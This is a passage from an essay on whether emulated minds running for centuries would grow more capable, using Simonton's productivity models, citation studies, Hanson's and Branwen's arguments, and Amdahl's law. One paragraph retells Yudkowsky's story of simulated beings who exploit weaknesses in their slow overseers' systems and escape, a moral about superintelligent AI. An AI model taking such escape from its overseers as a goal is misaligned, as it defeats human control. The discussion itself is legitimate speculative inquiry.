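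Proofs also suit long runs because a computer can check each step. In Epoch's experiment, by contrast, each test of an idea used part of a limited budget and gave a noisy score. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

### Differences between these machines and an emulated person

A language model usually learns nothing lasting from its work. Its connection strengths stay fixed while it runs, so after a month on one problem it starts the next with the same abilities, unless someone gives it notes or trains it further. An emulated person would learn from every attempt. Experiments that only give a model longer to work therefore leave out learning, the main way centuries of thought might make a person more able. The training side of the Hex experiment is a better guide to the effect of learning,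 though no human learns by playing millions of games against themselves.

A language model can take in several books' worth of text at once, and any word of it can affect the next token. A person can relate about four variables at a time and has to look everything else up again. But the models that Gema and colleagues tested made mistakes on logic puzzles with only a few dozen facts, so having all the text available did not guarantee that they would use it correctly. Those mistakes may come from how developers trained the models to write out long reasoning, in which case we could learn little from them about human brains. People have weaknesses of their own, such as boredom and a habit of stopping when an answer feels right.

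Even a proof-checking computer would help an emulated person less than it helps a language model, unless the computer were sped up too. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a check that takes one minute of calendar time would keep the person waiting for what feels like nearly 17 hours.

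## Whether a mind with centuries to think would keep having new ideas

An emulated person who had to wait 17 hours for an answer could work on something else, as long as they still had something worth working on. People who hope that centuries of study would make a better thinker assume that this person would never run out of such work. No one has had a career that long, so the evidence comes from ordinary careers of a few decades. Researchers have fitted several models to those careers, and the models give vastly different predictions when extended to a thousand years.

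### A stock of ideas that runs down

The psychologist Dean Simonton published one of the most successful of these models in 1984 and developed it in 1997. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the later paper, Simonton thinks of creation as combining ideas one already has, largely by trial and error, because nobody can tell in advance which combinations will be fruitful. Most combinations are useless. Simonton calls the number of workable combinations a person could ever produce their initial creative potential, *m*.

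At any moment, some of these ideas have not yet occurred to the person, some are in a notebook awaiting development, and the rest are finished works. Each year the person thinks of a fixed share *a* of the ideas that remain and finishes a fixed share *b* of those in the notebook. Few works appear at first, because the notebook is nearly empty. Output rises as it fills, then falls as the person runs out of ideas to put in it. These assumptions lead to the formula

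*p*(*t*) = *c*(e⁻ᵃᵗ − e⁻ᵇᵗ), with *c* = *abm* ÷ (*b* − *a*)

where *t* is the number of years since the career began, *p*(*t*) is the number of works finished per year at that point, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Simonton calls *a* the ideation rate and *b* the elaboration rate. The constant *c* only sets the height of the curve.

To find the output of an endless career, one adds up *p*(*t*) over all future years:

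*c* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) = [*abm* ÷ (*b* − *a*)] × [(*b* − *a*) ÷ *ab*] = *m*

The total therefore approaches *m* but never exceeds it. *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (Xie, 2019) gives Simonton's values as *a* = 0.04, *b* = 0.05 and *c* = 61, so *m* is 305.

| Year of career | Works finished per year | Total so far | Share of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 69 | 22% |
| 40 | 4.1 | 162 | 53% |
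| 60 | 2.5 | 227 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 285 | 94% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 304.5 | 99.9% |

Such a person finishes 162 works in an ordinary 40-year career and only 143 more afterward, so an endless career yields 1.9 times as many works as an ordinary one. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would reach year 100 in about five weeks, with 20 works left to write. Learning to work faster wouldn't raise the total. Doubling both *a* and *b* would move the peak from year 22 to year 11 and leave the total at 305.

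By this formula, the person in year 60 still finishes half as many works as at the peak, and slightly more than in an average year of the first decade. In UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, Simonton describes late careers in much the same way. But the emulated person has hundreds of years after year 60, and the formula predicts almost no new works in nearly all of them.

### Whether the stock is really fixed

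Simonton's assumption that *m* is fixed at the start makes sense for people who do most of their learning before their careers begin. According to Hambrick, *m* is the useful fraction of all the combinations of ideas a person can form, and it depends on how richly those ideas connect. Someone who keeps learning can form more combinations. If the useful fraction stays the same, doubling the number of ideas they know roughly quadruples the number of useful pairs.

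A small change to the model allows for this. Suppose study adds three workable ideas a year to the stock. Output still rises and falls, but it levels off at three works a year instead of zero, because in the long run a person finishes ideas as fast as new ones arrive. After 1,000 years they would have finished about 3,200 works. The long-run rate depends entirely on how many workable ideas each year of study adds. A mind that forgot old subjects as fast as it learned new ones might have few new ideas, which would be a milder version of Vinge's repeating tape loop.

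A rival model has no stock of ideas to use up. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* attributes it to a researcher named Huber. In this model, the chance of producing a work in any given period is the person's current ability multiplied by a constant for the field, so someone whose ability held steady would keep producing at the same rate for life.

The records of real careers do not settle which model is right. Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023), in *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, studied the yearly publications of 8,493 leading Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines, adjusting for the general rise in publication rates. For 39 per cent, output rose to a single peak and fell, roughly as in Simonton's curve. For 35 per cent, it was still rising, but many of these researchers were young. Among researchers with careers of more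 than 24 years, 65 per cent had a single peak and 19 per cent were still rising. Only 9 per cent of the senior researchers whose output had been rising in their early years kept it rising.

That supports Simonton, but other data do not. Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, followed 13,680 professors in Quebec and found that the output of the most active levelled off after 50 and stayed level until retirement. Xie could not fit Simonton's formula to data on computer scientists. Xie suspects this is because many students publish a paper or two and then leave research, and thinks the formula may still fit people with long careers.

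Physicists' output may even accelerate over their careers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. With *t* as the time since a physicist's first paper, their total number of papers grew roughly as *t*¹·⁵⁵ if their best paper had few citations, and as *t*²·⁰⁵ if it had a great many. Some of that growth probably comes from the whole profession publishing more.

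Suppose four people each finish 162 works in their first 40 years, and each then follows one of these patterns for a thousand years.

| Pattern | Works in 40 years | Works in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simonton's fixed stock | 162 | 305 |
| Steady rate | 162 | about 4,050 |
| Growth as *t*¹·⁵⁵ | 162 | about 24,000 |
| Growth as *t*²·⁰⁵ | 162 | about 119,000 |

The last person would be writing two papers every three days by the end, which is absurd. The endless lack of new work in the first row may be equally absurd. All four patterns describe some real careers reasonably well, and 40 years is too short to show which would continue. Hambrick makes the related point that researchers can estimate *m* only once a career is under way, from the same record of works it is meant to explain.

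### More papers and better papers

A person might keep producing work for centuries without producing anything better. To test whether scientists improve, Sinatra and colleagues looked at when each physicist published their most influential paper, which they defined as the one most cited in the ten years after it appeared. It was equally likely to be the first paper, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

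Most physicists published their best paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they published more papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, the best papers were spread across careers in the same way as before. Simonton had similarly argued that the ratio of major works to all works stays the same throughout a career, so people have most of their successes, and most of their failures, when they are most productive.

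Sinatra and colleagues explain the pattern by treating a paper's impact as the product of two numbers. One is luck, which varies from project to project and has the same distribution for everyone. The other is the scientist's factor *Q*, which measures how much they make of whatever project they choose. Sinatra and colleagues studied 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each, and estimated *Q* separately from the first and second halves of each physicist's papers. In 95 per cent of cases, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

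This counts somewhat against the idea that experience makes people smarter in sense (b). These physicists had spent decades learning, yet their typical paper had no more influence at the end of their careers than at the beginning. However, citations compare a scientist with contemporaries, who are learning too. Because of the burden of knowledge, someone who holds their place for 30 years while the field advances may have learned a great deal just to keep up. The field would barely advance while an emulated person did the same learning, so it might put them ahead. Ageing could also have cancelled some of the benefit of experience. Sinatra and colleagues do not claim to know what *Q* consists of, but they list education, the scientist's institution and the size of the field among the things that might affect it.

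If *Q* really is constant, extra centuries improve a person's best work only by giving them more chances to be lucky. The natural logarithm of the luck factor follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.93, and so a standard deviation of 0.964. On average, the best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.508 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.852 above it. The best of 10,000 papers should therefore beat the best of 100 by a factor of about

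e^(0.964 × (3.852 − 2.508)) ≈ 3.7

At five papers a year, 100 papers take 20 years and 10,000 take 2,000 years. The best of the 10,000 would be less than four times as influential as the best of the 100. For someone with Simonton's fixed stock, the best of all 305 works would be only about a fifth more influential than the best of the first 162.

Differences in *Q* matter far more than this. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best of them, while a physicist with a *Q* of 10 can expect 250 for the best of 100. By the same arithmetic, the first physicist would need nearly half a million papers to match the second, which would take about 90,000 years at five papers a year.

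An emulation could have those years, since a mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through them in about a month. In sense (c), then, a modest physicist might eventually equal an excellent one. But the calculation assumes that luck keeps following the same curve far beyond the data, and that the modest physicist never runs out of fresh projects. It also compares only the physicists' influence. Among many middling papers, the modest physicist might eventually write one that everybody cites, yet never find the theory that the better physicist would have found.

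### Experience without ageing

Even a person with endless ideas might become worse at recognising the good ones. The economist Robin Hanson, who has tried to predict in detail an economy of emulated workers, thinks people today are most productive at about 40 to 50 and that emulations would peak at a subjective age somewhere between 50 and a few centuries. After that, he expects experience to make their minds less flexible, even without any decay, until they can no longer compete with younger minds. They would then have to retire, perhaps by running much more slowly. Hanson offers this as an informed guess. If he is right, a person who thought for a thousand subjective years would spend most of them past their peak.

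Ordinary careers are not a direct test of the guess, because scientists' bodies age while their experience grows. There is some evidence that failing abilities aren't the main reason researchers' output falls with age. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018) cites research in which people's abilities decline markedly only from about the age of 80. Yet different studies have found output peaking at 40, 50 or 60, and among Italian full professors it falls steadily with age. Sunahara and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including some loss of intellectual power, parenthood, the reduced urgency that comes with an established reputation, and administrative work, which an emulated scholar could avoid.

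Differences between fields also suggest that ageing alone does not explain the decline in output. Simonton expects poets to peak and decline earlier than historians, although poets' bodies age no faster. His formula also counts years from the start of the career, so a person who starts at 40 should peak later than one who starts at 25. If ageing alone were responsible, both would decline at about the same age. But by Simonton's account, output falls because people use up their ideas, and an emulated person would do that just as surely without ageing.

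Experience can also do harm more directly. Simonton's *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise* (2000) compared the success of 911 operas by 59 classical composers with seven measures of the composer's experience, such as years since first lessons and number of operas already written. Experience helped, but in some cases too much of it seemed to make a composer's operas less successful, and variety could make up for this. Composers are a small and unusual group, and they all aged as they gained experience. Still, the result suggests that an emulated person would do better to keep changing subjects than to spend 500 years on one.

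Another version of the Quebec study, *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*, gives some reason for hope. It found that the average impact of professors' papers fell until they were about 50 and then rose. The rise may have little to do with their minds, however, because older professors are more likely to lead teams and to have money for research, advantages that an emulated person thinking alone would not have.

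Whenever an emulated person became too rigid, someone could restart them from a copy of their brain saved at a subjective age of 30. The restarted person would be as flexible as they were at 30, but would have forgotten everything since, apart from what their older self had written down for them. If Simonton is right, they would also have the same stock of 305 ideas, many of which the first career would already have used up.

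Restarting the mind from a copy saved at age 18 and having it study a different subject might provide a new stock of ideas. Ten careers of 100 years each would then yield about 2,850 works instead of 305. But the copies would be more like ten siblings than one very old scholar. None would have more than a century's experience, and none would know several subjects, which was the main reason for expecting centuries of study to raise ability. Ten ordinary computers, each running one copy at normal speed, could do the same.

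Saving a copy at the peak would be better. Suppose the person is at their best at 150, when they know a dozen subjects and can still change their mind. A copy saved at that age could work on a new problem for a few decades, write up the results and stop, and another copy from the same age could take the next problem. Hanson expects something similar in his emulated economy, where one worker would train and many copies would then use the training. Reusing the saved copy would prevent the decline, but also any further growth, since each copy would begin with only what the person knew at 150.

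### Working alone in a slow world

Ideas also come from other people, who would seem almost stopped to an emulated person. Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores this problem using a room where a year passes for every day outside, taken from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Nothing can go in or out until the year is up, so the people inside have only what they brought with them.

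Branwen thinks that a researcher would find the room nearly useless. If a hard disk failed, or they needed a book they hadn't packed, work would stop until the door opened. Lack of criticism would do more damage. Researchers constantly explain and defend their work to others, and Branwen argues that without this they follow false trails, make small mistakes that ruin all their later work, and reinvent what another field has known for years. People are worse at finding flaws in their own ideas than in someone else's. Taking a group along would help, but groups can agree on a mistake, and may lack the one expert they need. The novelist Neal Stephenson imagined scholars who shut themselves away for a thousand years and emerged with great discoveries. Branwen expects that real scholars who did this would almost certainly waste their time.

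An emulated person would have an easier time, and Branwen gives several reasons besides freedom from ageing. They could send messages out and receive answers. The answers would seem slow, but they would arrive one at a time instead of all at once when the door opened. The person could work on other projects while they waited. They would not have to store or grow food, because the outside world would supply electricity and hardware. They could also slow down to ordinary speed whenever they wanted a conversation.

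Slowing down has a price, which Amdahl's law makes clear. The law comes from computing, where it limits how much faster a program can run if programmers speed up only part of it. If *f* is the share of the work that gets faster and *S* is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *S*)

Suppose a scholar needs one hour of discussion with ordinary people for every eight hours of solitary thought. Then *f* is 8/9, and the scholar's work as a whole goes only 8.9 times faster at a speed-up factor of 1,000, and just under nine times faster at a factor of a million. To keep the same ratio of discussion to thought, an emulated person running at 1,000 times human speed would spend nearly 24 hours of every calendar day talking at ordinary speed and about 11 minutes thinking at full speed.

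Sped-up thinkers could think for longer if they made do with less criticism from others. Someone who always ran at full speed would get one calendar year's worth of replies in a thousand subjective years. Mathematicians might manage on that, but philosophers and historians, who have no proofs to check, would have a harder time.

Other emulated people running at the same speed could provide criticism without delay, and Hanson's economy would have plenty of them. The thought experiment has only one person, whose only critics would be copies. A copy that had shared the same 200 years would probably miss the same mistakes. A copy saved before the person took up a theory would have no stake in it and might judge it as critically as it would a stranger's work, though it would still have the person's original prejudices. It is unclear whether this would keep someone from wasting a century, but Branwen's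 prisoners would not have even this much help.

### How far thought can stretch a little data

Waiting matters less if a fast mind can learn a great deal from the few observations that arrive. Yudkowsky argued that it can in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting a message that ends after about a month and a half. It contains 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, roughly the text of one novel. Physicists and cryptographers spend years on it and develop rival theories about the kind of universe it came from. One theory is that the message shows objects in five-dimensional space.

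The people turn out to be living in a computer simulation, and the aliens who run it think far more slowly than they do. In a later version of the story, summarised in a forum post called *That Alien Message The Animation*, people study the aliens for millions of subjective years, find weaknesses in their systems, use these to build machines outside the simulation, and escape. Yudkowsky draws a moral about superintelligent AI. He thinks such an AI, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would come up with general relativity as a possible explanation within a few frames.

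This argument has some merit. A single yes-or-no observation can rule out half of the theories under consideration, so 20 well-chosen observations can pick out one theory from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Four million bits could in principle distinguish far more theories than anyone could think of. Scientists often use much less of their data than they could, and a person with centuries to think could go back over old records and find what others had missed.

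But the observations have to bear on the question. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by only about one part in a billion over how an apple falls to the ground. A video that shows the apple's position to one part in a thousand is too imprecise to distinguish them, and thinking about it for a million years would not make it more precise. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would come up with Einstein's theory, not that it could confirm it. Coming up with the theory would be the harder step for a human mind, because the apple's fall fits Newton's theory and so nothing in the video would prompt the person to look for another.

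The story also gives its heroes advantages other than speed. They are a whole civilisation and many of them are geniuses, so their success would be weak evidence about one ordinary person at high speed even if it had really happened. And because the author knows the answer in advance, he can make sure the clues are good enough.

A similar problem arose with a real program that worked out physical laws from measurements. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, some readers saw the program as support for Yudkowsky's claim. One critic pointed out that the programmers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had given it a situation where that advice was sure to work. In most of life, nobody knows beforehand which quantities those are. The critic argued that most of the work is finding the right hypothesis to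 consider, and that the programmers had already done it. Yudkowsky agreed that the program didn't support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

Hutter's doubt is more general. He thinks there may be a limit to what anyone can get from a small amount of information, though he is less sure of this than of the limit on how much information a slow mind can digest. He remarks elsewhere that a library of all possible books contains no information. Similarly, an emulated person with endless time could write down every theory that would fit on a page, but the true one would be useless to them without some way of picking it out.

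The emulated person would, however, start with far more than the half a megabyte in Yudkowsky's story. A library of ten million books would take them thousands of subjective years to read, and it would probably include many observations that nobody has explained. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity 56 years later. An emulated person who noticed such a discrepancy could spend far longer on it than anyone has, and would have to wait for new data only once they had several rival explanations to choose between.
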